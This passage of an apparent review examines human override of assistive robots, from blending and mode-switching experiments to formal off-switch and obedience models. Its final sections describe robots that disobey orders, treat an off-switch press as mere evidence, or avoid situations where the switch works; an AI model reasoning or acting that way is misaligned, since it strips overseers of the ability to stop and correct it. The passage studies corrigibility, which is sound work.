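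The test also overstates the certainty of the correlation because it treats the 120 points as independent, though they come from 24 people with five grasps each. More importantly, raising α both shortens the path and reduces agency, so the two would be correlated even if people who felt more in control at a given level of assistance performed just as well as everyone else. The study shows that increasing this kind of assistance improved performance and reduced agency, but not that a designer has to give up performance to preserve agency. Collier and colleagues note that some grasps at high α had nearly ideal paths and agency above neutral.

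When the robot lacks the right goal, users can perform worse and feel less in control. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people control a robot arm by teleoperation alone and with two kinds of assistance. One kind worked from a list of object positions, and the other found objects with a camera on the robot's wrist. In one task, the target stood behind two other objects and was missing from the list. The list-based assistance kept pulling the arm towards the two objects on its list, and one user thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". This assistance performed significantly worse than teleoperation. Average ratings of control fell from 5.78 to 4.06 out of 7, and frustration rose from 1.61 to 5.28.

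Users still reached the target. Belsare and colleagues credit a limit of 0.8 on the robot's share, but the way the software computed its confidence must also have helped. The software weighted agreement with the joystick at 0.3 and the arm's nearness to the object at 0.7. If a user pushed directly away from an object at full strength, the software's confidence in that object could not exceed 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, however close the arm was, so pushing back reduced the robot's share.

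The camera-based assistance did much better because it could detect the target. When users stocked a shelf while another person kept putting out more drinks, it was significantly faster than teleoperation and took less joystick effort. Its control rating was 4.61, against 6.22 for teleoperation, although the study doesn't mark the difference as significant. This looks more like a real trade-off, since users gained speed and ease for the control they lost. *SAPS* (2026) also avoids a fixed list of goals, but does so by blending the user's commands with those of a pretrained robot model. It includes a case study in a user's home and an office study with 14 able-bodied people.

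The order of the trials can also distort a comparison. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), 12 participants always used manual control first, then three kinds of assistance in varying order. Practice could make any assisted method look better than it is. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by balancing the order of all four methods.

### Assistance that raises the sense of agency

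Assistance toward a goal people already have can make them feel that their own actions are working better, as in the dot-steering experiment by Wen and colleagues. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) tested whether this effect holds as automation increases. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They weren't told that the computer was reducing their error by a fixed percentage. A cursor that should have been 90 pixels off appeared about 60 pixels off at 33 percent automation and 9 pixels off at 90 percent.

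On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control higher with 33 percent automation than with none. Ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent did not differ significantly from ratings under full manual control, and they fell below the manual level only at 95 percent and above. Ratings also fell when the computer made the errors 66 percent larger.

This study uses the same blending rule as the robot arm study but applies it to positions, so the cursor appears at α × the centre of the bar + (1 − α) × the user's position. Participants' sense of agency persisted at α values up to 0.9 on the screen but had dropped significantly by 0.5 on the arm. One likely reason is that people tracking a bar are already close to its centre, so the computer's corrections are small, as in the 20-degree column of the table above. Another is that participants in the arm study knew the assistance varied and had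 to judge how much they were getting, which would draw attention to it. Concealing the assistance can't fully explain the difference, because Ueda and colleagues cite a replication of the dot-steering result in which participants knew they were being assisted.

Whether the person keeps acting throughout may also matter. Ueda and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which the computer took over whole steps of avoiding a collision, first choosing the heading, then entering it, then executing it. Participants' sense of agency fell as the computer took over more steps.

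Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small contribution may be enough to maintain an operator's sense of agency. They may be right about the feeling, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much authority to give an operator. At 90 percent automation, a participant who tried to hold the cursor 100 pixels to the left of the centre would have seen it only 10 pixels to the left. Participants didn't notice how little authority they had because they had no reason to move the cursor away from the centre.

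Assistance can also act on the person's hand. In *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026), people guided a simulated surgical instrument along a wire while the hand controller pushed them gently towards the right path. Simple linear guidance significantly reduced contacts with the wire and completion time. Ratings of agency were somewhat higher with guidance, but only as a descriptive trend. The robot still follows the user's hand, and the user can feel the correction and push through it. That may be why a guiding force is easier to accept than a blend that changes the command after the user has given it.

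In Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Affective Shared Autonomy*, participants rated their control higher with assistance, even though the robot sometimes took over completely. Thirty people operated a pair of robot arms in three groups of ten. The first group had no assistance, the second had assistance triggered by the geometry of the task, and the third had assistance when software judged from their faces, heart signals and movements that they were struggling. Their average ratings of overall control were 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively. The study reports no significance tests for these ratings, and the differences may be partly due to chance because each group had different people.

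The software's ability to recognize emotions also probably does not explain why the third group felt more in control, since it identified the right emotional state only 26 percent of the time. Feeling more in control did not mean better results, either. On the hardest task, putting test tubes in a rack, the third group completed 40 percent of the work on average, compared with 53 percent without assistance.

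Badly matched assistance reduces users' control. In a simulated navigation study, *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), participants complained that one method sometimes ignored their commands and approached the goal in ways they didn't want. They found it unpredictable and felt unsafe. All of them said the study's own method gave a suitable level of assistance, although it also sometimes overrode them, and 2.7 percent of its trials were left unfinished.

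### What people choose

After the five fixed levels, Collier and colleagues also let participants set α themselves, a control that many people in surveys ask for, using a dial that started at 0.5. Participants grasped a thin bottle, which was fairly easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which was harder. Each person made eight attempts, for a total of 192. The researchers told them that time didn't matter, so nobody had to accept help just to be quick.

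Participants did not move the dial while using the arm in 66.7 percent of trials (128 trials), and the average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent (about 103 trials). Participants could also set the dial before they started, so in at least 25 of the 128 trials they must have chosen another setting in advance and kept it. A change large enough for most people to notice occurred during only 15.6 percent of trials.

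When people moved away from the middle, they more often chose help than control. In 20.3 percent of trials (about 39) the average setting was around 1, and in 4.7 percent (about nine) it was around 0. The same people had reported less agency at high α, but they may not have cared much about feeling in control of an arm fetching a golf ball. Respondents to the household survey, by contrast, insisted on control when a mistake could harm somebody.

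The many trials near 0.5 are harder to interpret. An equal blend may have suited people, or they may have assumed the researchers had picked a sensible value. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using a dial while steering was too demanding. Starting some trials at 0.2 and others at 0.8 would help separate these explanations. If people left the dial alone in both cases, the setting would reflect inertia more than preference. Gopinath and colleagues had people tune the assistance between attempts, when they weren't steering, and all 17 settled on a level they were satisfied with.

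Direct comparisons also show that many people choose assistance despite feeling less in control. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, most participants preferred camera-based assistance for stocking the shelf and for reaching the object behind the others. Nobody preferred list-based assistance when the target was missing from its list, and 38 percent preferred teleoperation.

Three of the 18 users chose teleoperation on every task, including one where the assistance had perfect information. They used more joystick input than average on all three tasks, although they had learned in training to trust the robot when it was right. Their average trust rating was 6.0 out of 7 for teleoperation and about 4 for each of the two kinds of assistance. Better goal prediction might not change these users' preference, so they would still need a way to switch the assistance off.

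## Experiments in which people can take work back from the robot

Even people who trust a robot's assistance have reasons to switch it off, because software and operators have trouble at different moments and an operator who can change modes can use whichever is working better. In experiments with remotely driven robots, people did better when they could switch freely than when they had to drive by hand throughout. Letting the software switch modes too has had mixed results, because it sometimes took control from people who were acting sensibly. People also switch, or fail to switch, for reasons that have little to do with performance.

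### Free switching against a single mode

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework for controlling a remotely operating mobile robot* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people drove a simulated rescue robot through a maze and back, seeing only its camera picture and a map. They steered with a joystick in manual mode, and in autonomous mode they clicked on a point on the map and the robot drove there. Each person did one run in each mode and one under human-initiative control, in which they could change modes at any time by pressing a button.

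In every run, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser readings in one part of the maze, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing a pair of three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the two shapes were the same. They told operators to put the cards first and to drive only if they could spare the attention.

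| Average per run | Free switching | Manual only | Autonomous only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 413.6 s | 429.6 s | 483.9 s |
| Collisions | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 419.2 s | 453.9 s | 490.0 s |
| Rated workload | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

When people could switch freely between manual and autonomous control, they finished 16 seconds sooner than when they drove by hand and 70 seconds sooner than when the robot drove itself. They had about as few collisions as the autonomous robot and less than a quarter as many as under manual control. Adding ten seconds for each collision would increase the advantage over manual driving to about 35 seconds.

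Operators who could switch control did best because the cards and the bad sensor readings never came at the same time. They could let the robot drive while they answered the cards and take control back when the readings went bad. Under manual control, some people tried to drive and answer the cards at the same time, and most of the collisions happened then. Under autonomy, operators had to leave the driving to the robot even when sensor noise impaired its driving.

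The design therefore ensured that either the person or the software was always fit to drive. If the noise and the cards had occurred at the same time, switching would have helped much less. The operators had also trained with both kinds of trouble until they could finish a practice course without a collision, so they knew what a failing sensor looked like. Untrained people facing an unfamiliar fault would probably benefit less from switching.

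On the other hand, the experiment may understate the drawbacks of full autonomy. If the robot got stuck in a corner during an autonomous run, the experimenter told the operator to free it with the joystick. So even the condition meant to exclude manual driving had an emergency override, without which a stuck robot would never have finished.

Free switching took more effort than autonomy, presumably because operators had to keep deciding whether they or the robot should drive. They described it as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it to either mode alone.

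### Taking the switch away from the operator

Someone absorbed in a puzzle may forget to hand over the robot. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built software that could change the mode itself. It compares the robot's speed with the speed that a route planner, working from a clean map, would expect. The gap between the two is the error, and the software keeps a running average of it:

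new average = 0.06 × current error + 0.94 × previous average

A brief hesitation hardly affects this average. If the robot stalls completely, the error stays at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and the average takes 20 updates to climb from zero past the threshold of 0.07. The researchers had searched for the values that best reproduced the moments when people switched in the 2016 experiment, so the software partly imitated human overrides.

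An earlier version switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version sorts errors into overlapping categories of small, medium and large. It switches only when the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because a reversing robot is probably already getting out of trouble.

Of the 24 people in the 2016 experiment, 16 came back to drive through the same maze. In one run, both they and the software could change the mode (mixed-initiative control), and in the other, only the software could. The table also gives the same people's results from 2016, when only they could change the mode.

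| Average per run | Both could switch | Only the software could | Only the person could (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 374.2 s | 392.3 s | 418.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Rated workload | 33.2 | 28.9 | 43.6 |
| Changes of mode | 13.6 | 3.1 | 10.4 |

Comparing the two new runs is the most direct test of what happens when people lose their switch. The same people did both, in varying order, with the same software. Without the switch they took 18.1 seconds longer, a significant difference of about 5 percent. But they found the work slightly easier, probably because they no longer had to think about when to switch.

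A 5 percent loss is modest, and the gain took effort from the operators. When both the operators and the software could change modes, the operators made about 12 of the 13.6 changes in an average run and the software made 1.3. When the software decided alone, it made only about three, so many of the operators' changes were probably unnecessary. Chiou and colleagues also suspect that practice contributed to the advantage, because in 2016 these operators had already learned when changing modes helps. Newcomers might have gained less from being able to change modes.

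The test also suited the software, which had the operator's intended destination. It therefore measures how useful an override is when the software is seldom wrong about the task. In the blending experiments, by contrast, the arm kept reaching for the wrong object.

The 2016 figure of 418.5 seconds is a weaker comparison because practice alone could have made people faster. They were 44 seconds faster when the software could switch as well, but by then everyone had driven the maze, used the controls and solved the cards in the 2016 runs seven months earlier. They also got through a set of cards in 34.5 seconds when both could switch, compared with 40 seconds in 2016. Perhaps the software left them more attention for the cards, but they may simply have got better at comparing shapes.

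In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people each made five identical runs, and their performance improved with repetition. Because practice matters with robots of this kind, a fair test of adding the software's switch would need the human-only runs in the same rotation as the others.

### Operators and software that reverse each other

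Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin ran a test of this kind with a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier experiment, searched three places for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each search, the operator had to mark their finds on a paper floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disturbed its laser.

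| Average per run | Only the person could switch | Both could switch | Manual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | 366.3 s |
| Rated workload | 25.9 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| Changes of mode | 9.1 | 15.1 | – |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than manual driving, by 38 seconds. Mixed-initiative control fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Mixed control's large advantage in the maze therefore did not reappear once the order of the runs varied, although the building was also harder for the software to assess.

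Much of the trouble arose when operators had good reasons to leave the planned route. Some drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or moved the robot to get better light on it. Others needed time to get past the box. The software detected only that the robot had stopped making progress towards its destination, so it switched to autonomous driving. Operators who had not finished then took back control. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each change before making another, but the manoeuvres often took longer.

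The number of switches fits this account. An average run had six more mode changes under mixed control than when only the operators could switch. The software made 3.4 of the extra changes and the operators made the other 2.6. That is about what one would expect if the operators reversed most of the software's decisions, though the averages cannot show who reversed whom.

Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. The conflict over control may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow. Chiou and colleagues mention both explanations and consider the conflict the main reason mixed control did worse here than in the maze. Many operators said they generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive. Some thought it redundant because pressing the button themselves was easy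 enough.

The building test had no run in which only the software could switch. Such a run would have been a harder test of removing the override than the maze was, because these operators wanted to go to places off the planned route. Without a button, the robot might have driven away from a sign before the operator had read it. The 5 percent loss in the maze therefore probably underestimates the benefit of an override when the software has no information about the person's goal. Software that detected exploration, or requested confirmation before taking over, might avoid some of these struggles.

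### How disuse develops

A takeover turns into disuse when the operator does not want to hand the work back. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this using a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, summarizes the resulting rule that people use the automation when they trust it more than their own ability and work by hand when their self-confidence is higher.

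The rule explains why two people can treat the same machine differently, and why a good machine can go unused. If an operator rates her trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and her own skill at 8, she works by hand. If an engineer then improves the controller until it deserves a trust rating of 9, she is unlikely to find out because she isn't using it.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, modelled how trust and self-confidence changed over time. Trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a close fit, though a model that adjusts for each person separately should fit fairly well. The individual leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation, so some operators started out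 closer to disuse than others.

A single fault affected trust over several trials. Lewis and colleagues report that when faults were continual, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials and then slowly recovered while the faults continued, presumably because operators learned what to expect and how to work around it. Other research in their review found that faults need not reduce trust if people know about them in advance. Distrust spread to other functions of the faulty subsystem but not to similar, independent ones.

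People were also worse at handing work over than at taking it back. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances hampered manual control, very few switched to automatic, and some carried on by hand until the process failed catastrophically. Convenience can't explain this, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command.

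The operators in the rescue maze, by contrast, handed over control when the cards came out. They had practised doing so, and the cards made it clear that they were about to be distracted. A person whose manual control is slowly getting worse has no such signal. An override seems to protect well against bad automation, but it does little for an operator who doesn't notice that she is struggling.

Lewis and colleagues mention later work on the balance of trust and self-confidence, with a higher level of automation, that did not find similar results. In that work, trust depended on what the system did, such as giving false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operator's own traits and history.

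#### Robots that become unreliable

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants take a real robot through a slalom course, where they had to pass each gate on the correct side. Participants could let the robot drive itself or use a shared mode, in which they drove and the robot guarded against collisions. At set points on the course, the autonomous mode became unreliable and sometimes turned the wrong way. Secondary tasks kept participants so busy that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time.

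The drops in reliability changed people's trust, how often and when they switched, and how well they thought they had performed. More surprisingly, a regression showed that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

Published accounts conflict about which way people switched. In their summary of the study, Chiou and colleagues write that participants switched to autonomy when the assistance became less reliable. They probably have the direction reversed, since the autonomous mode was the one that failed. In a companion analysis, *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld, Desai and colleagues expected people to trust the robot less and move from autonomy to the shared mode. Chiou and colleagues also report that people waited longer to return to autonomy after it recovered than they had waited to leave it. This would fit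 Lee and Moray's finding that people are more reluctant to hand work over than to take it back, but the summary gives no times.

People switched more often when reliability fell in the middle of a run, and they took twice as long to leave autonomy as they did after an early drop. Middle and late drops also hurt their trust at the end of the run the most. A few minutes of reliable operation at the start may make people slower to believe that something has gone wrong.

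Most mode changes did not follow a failure. The robot announced every wrong turn aloud, with the running total and the penalty, and Kaniarasu and colleagues counted how many mode changes followed these warnings.

| When reliability dropped | Changes of mode | After a warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern B (early) | 125 | 11 | 8.8% |
| Pattern C (middle) | 181 | 17 | 9.4% |
| Pattern D | 94 | 11 | 11.7% |

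Warnings preceded only 39 of 400 switches. Some of the others were returns to autonomy, and some may have been precautions before a difficult gate. A log of switches is therefore a poor record of when people thought the robot had failed.

Among people who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings accumulate trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but used autonomy more (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these people could not tell the robot's failures from their own, so they accepted whichever mode was easier. A simpler explanation is that the robot made its wrong turns while driving itself, so anyone who left it in autonomous mode longer would hear more warnings and have more reason to distrust it. Either way, people under pressure kept using a robot they distrusted because driving it themselves would have been too demanding.

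People who distrust a robot may still follow it in an emergency. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot took people to a waiting room by a roundabout route and then led them through a staged fire evacuation. Even those who had rated it a bad guide followed it. People were less likely to follow unreliable robots in an earlier simulation of the same situation, so on-screen simulations may not predict how people behave in a real building.

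Ignoring a robot's advice takes less effort than taking over the driving, but people in one experiment still mostly followed it. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012), 12 people steered a small robot through a maze marked on the floor while its screen recommended directions. They could see the maze and were free to ignore the robot, which sometimes led them the long way round or into a dead end. They disregarded only 38 of 514 directions, about 7 percent. This figure probably understates how often people rejected the advice, because the robot adapted its directions after each deviation, so someone who chose a whole new path might be counted as disobeying only once. Average trust fell after the bad routes and recovered after a final good one, though the changes were not significant. Several people gave the robot 10 out of 10 at first, but nobody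 did so again.

### Personality and habit

Some people switch modes often whatever the robot does. Among the 16 people who drove the rescue robot through the maze twice, those who switched often in 2016 did so again when the software could switch too, with a correlation of 0.85. The number of switches had no relation to how well they performed. Chiou and colleagues conclude from earlier data that operators switch because of the situation, because performance is getting worse, or because they tend to return to a preferred mode.

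Psychologists have looked for an explanation in locus of control, which is how far a person believes that events in their life depend on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on luck, fate or powerful people (an external locus). One might expect people with a strongly internal locus to resist handing a task to a robot.

The evidence is thin. In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, 2011), people steered a telepresence robot (one that lets someone move around and talk to others at a distance) through an obstacle course. With assistance, they hit fewer obstacles but took longer. Their locus of control and spatial ability mattered more than whether they had assistance. People with an internal locus were slower, and assistance seemed to hurt those with a very internal locus, though that result was not significant. Chiou and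 colleagues describe another shared-control study in which people with a highly internal locus performed as well as people with an average one, but gave the robot the most commands and often conflicted with it.

Chiou and colleagues measured locus of control in their 20 participants. Ten used human-initiative control, in which only the person could switch control, and ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the software could switch it too. In the first group, participants with a more internal locus trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −0.67. The second group showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that people who feel solely responsible have to decide deliberately to let go, and that those who never do so don't learn whether the robot is reliable. A robot that sometimes takes over by itself would give them a chance to find out.

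This result is tentative because it is one of many correlations the researchers tested in a group of ten people. Locus of control also had no clear relation to behaviour. People in both groups left the robot in autonomous mode for more than three-quarters of the time, and those with a more internal locus did not use that mode less or switch modes more. Nobody in the sample had a strongly external locus, so the study could not compare people at opposite ends of the trait.

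People's sense of mutual understanding with the robot seems to be a more useful predictor than their personality. In the mixed-initiative group, people who felt more strongly that they and the robot understood each other's intentions changed modes less (correlation of −0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). These correlations also come from ten people, and success may have made them feel that they understood the robot.

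### Whether an override makes automation more acceptable

Mason and colleagues suspected that their participants trusted the robot's directions partly because they were free to ignore them. They expected much lower trust without that freedom, but did not test this. If they are right, an override could increase the use of automation, because people would accept help they would otherwise refuse.

The best-known test is a forecasting study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which paid people to predict students' standardized test scores accurately. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust the forecasts by a limited amount. Participants who could make adjustments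 were also more accurate on average, because more of them used the model.

People were about as willing to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only 2 percentiles as when they could move them by 10. They seemed to want some control, even if only a little. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect and also found that letting people influence the algorithm's input did much less to increase their willingness to use it than letting them change its output.

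These results support giving people an override, but they apply only partly to robots. A forecaster has time to adjust a number, and a bad adjustment makes the forecast slightly less accurate. A robot's user may have a second to react and may hit something if she gets it wrong. A limit of 2 percentiles also makes the forecaster's mistakes harmless, but if a robot allowed only tiny corrections, users might feel comfortable even though they could not stop it before it hit a person.

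The nearest equivalent on a robot may be the nudge available on some telepresence robots, which lets users push the path to one side while the software goes on avoiding collisions. A user can keep further away from somebody, or approach something the planner has no data on, without steering the whole way. Nudging takes less work than switching to manual mode, but it gives the user less authority because the software still determines what counts as a collision.

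Other people accept automation without any such control. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had people act as assembly workers alongside robots. Either the person assigned all the tasks, the person chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned everything. The robot planned better than people did, and people preferred to leave the planning to it. When people planned, they tended to give themselves too much of the work.

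These participants gave up something different from what the forecasters did, which may explain why the two results look like opposites. They let a robot decide who would do which job, but still did their own jobs by hand. They also had little reason to object to the robot's plans, which served the goal set by the experiment well. The forecasters knew that the model made errors. People may insist on an override mainly when they expect to need one. The household survey also suggested this, since respondents wanted to control the allergic child's snack but not the watering of the plants.

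People who prefer to let the robot do the planning can still become less able to take it back. In later experiments with the same kind of task, Gombolay and colleagues found that people were less aware of what their team was doing when the robot made more of the decisions. A worker who is less aware may keep the right to overrule the plan but no longer know enough to improve it, like a driver who has to take over after a long period of passive monitoring.

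## Formal models of when an override pays

A person who no longer follows what a robot is doing may still have the right to override it, but doing so can make things worse. Formal models of this problem compare how often the person and the robot are wrong, how serious their mistakes are, and how much is lost by switching control between them. The inputs are usually assumptions, so the models are better at showing what the value of an override depends on than at predicting it.

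### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure whether the action it is considering is good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it.

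Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a cup. Picking it up is worth +10 if the user wants that cup and −10 if she doesn't, and the arm is 60 percent sure that she does. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the arm instead waits for her to allow or stop the action, and she never errs, the result is worth 10 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 6. The option to override is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4.

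Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at a rate e. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is better than 2 when e is below 0.4. If the arm is 90 percent sure, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.1.

| Choice | Arm 60% sure | Arm 90% sure |
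|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 8 |
| Wait for a user who never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Wait for a user who errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait for a user who errs 20% of the time | 4 | 7 |

When a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, the arm should wait for the user if the user errs less often than it does, so an override loses value as the robot improves. A more harmful mistake makes waiting worthwhile even for a less accurate user. Suppose picking up the right cup gains 10, but the wrong cup holds boiling water and picking it up loses 50. If the arm has a 90 percent chance of being right, acting has an expected value of 4 and waiting has an expected value of 9 − 14e, where e is the user's error rate. The arm should then wait even for a user who errs 35 percent of the time.

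Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever a robot believes, waiting for a person who never errs is at least as good as acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about what she wants. If the robot's model treats a press of the off switch as a random event, the robot has no reason to leave the switch working. A robot that is certain of its own judgment should wait only for a person who never errs.

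Another model assumes a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time and an action worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. The assumption that most errors are minor is optimistic for a sudden takeover, when people can make serious mistakes.

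In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption and let the person err at different rates on good and bad actions. Suppose the arm is 90 percent sure its action is good, and the person wrongly stops a share f of good actions and lets through a share m of bad ones. Waiting for her is then worth 9 − 9f − m, compared with 8 for acting at once. (The last term of the printed theorem has her success rate instead of her error rate, but the proof uses the correct rate.) Waiting is worth 8.05 if the user misses half of the bad actions but stops only 5 percent of the good ones, and 7.65 if she catches every bad action but stops 15 percent of the good ones. With a reliable robot, an override therefore helps only if the user seldom stops good actions.

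A user's error rate depends on what she has to do to override the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car to show an off switch to a toddler riding alone, but that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A user who steers a robot arm badly may still know exactly which cup she wants. Her error rate would be high if she had to take over by joystick and close to zero if she only had to say yes or no, so the same model can provide a reason to give her a veto and a reason not to make her steer.

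The basic game also leaves out the time and annoyance of being asked. If these reduce the payoff by 1 per question, the arm that is 60 percent sure should ask only when e is below 0.3, and the arm that is 90 percent sure shouldn't ask even a perfect user. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) include a penalty for messages and consider options that the person cannot rank. An ordinary stop button avoids the burden of asking because the robot keeps moving unless somebody presses it, but the user has to notice trouble in time.

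Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if designers try to make it safer by giving it too little confidence in its estimates, because it then cannot work out which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

These calculations rely on the robot's estimate of how likely it is to be right. If an arm estimates a 90 percent chance that it is right but is right only 60 percent of the time, it will act without waiting for a user who errs 20 percent of the time. It will then earn 2 on average, whereas waiting would have earned 4.

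*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives one order after another. The person giving the orders knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders so far and takes the action that is best according to that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else. Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value it produces compared with a robot that always obeys.

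An obedient robot can never do better than its orders. With a correct model, the best robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if she never errs. In simulations with ten possible actions, the learning robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Its eventual advantage over an obedient robot was larger with people who made more mistakes, though it learned from them more slowly.

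The argument for disobedience weakens when the robot's model lacks something the person cares about. If a planner assumes people care only about speed and safety, for example, the blind museum visitor's route along the wall may not be the best one under any preference in its model. A robot that relied on this kind of inference would then never follow her order, however often she repeated it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

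Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model, given each order alone, yields the same action. With one of their estimation methods, the actions should nearly always match if the model is complete. If they often differ, features are probably missing and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. They advise aiming eventually for robots that judge when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for assistive robots, whose designers cannot list everything a user might want. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds that users should be able to override a machine's refusal to follow a command.

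Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a more serious objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person values from her actions. Carey's example has a safe action that is always worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise. Only the person knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus into a plus, so it values the bad case at +54.

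The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it rates that action above the safe one in both cases. An off switch does not help if pressing it only gives the robot information. The robot may conclude from the press that the bad case applies, but by its own calculation that is a reason to continue. A faulty robot meets the bad case 5 percent of the time and loses 50 when it does, an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases gain at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

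If the designer hard-codes the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it takes the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. Even this safeguard fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. He recommends putting the stop in a small module that engineers can verify separately, so that the stop works even if the rest of the model is wrong.

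The trial period would not catch every fault. Carey describes a robot whose model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot appears to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the trial, and then it always performs the bad action.

A wheelchair-mounted arm is unlikely to plan ways to avoid being stopped, but the first part of the objection applies to it directly. When blending software treats joystick input as evidence about the user's goal, pulling back only gives it more evidence to interpret. If the user's goal isn't among those the software considers, it can keep misinterpreting that input. A stop that halts the arm whatever the software infers avoids this problem. A robot can use inference to decide when to help or ask, and have a separate stop for when the inference is wrong.

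### When each side sees different facts

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a software assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

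| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

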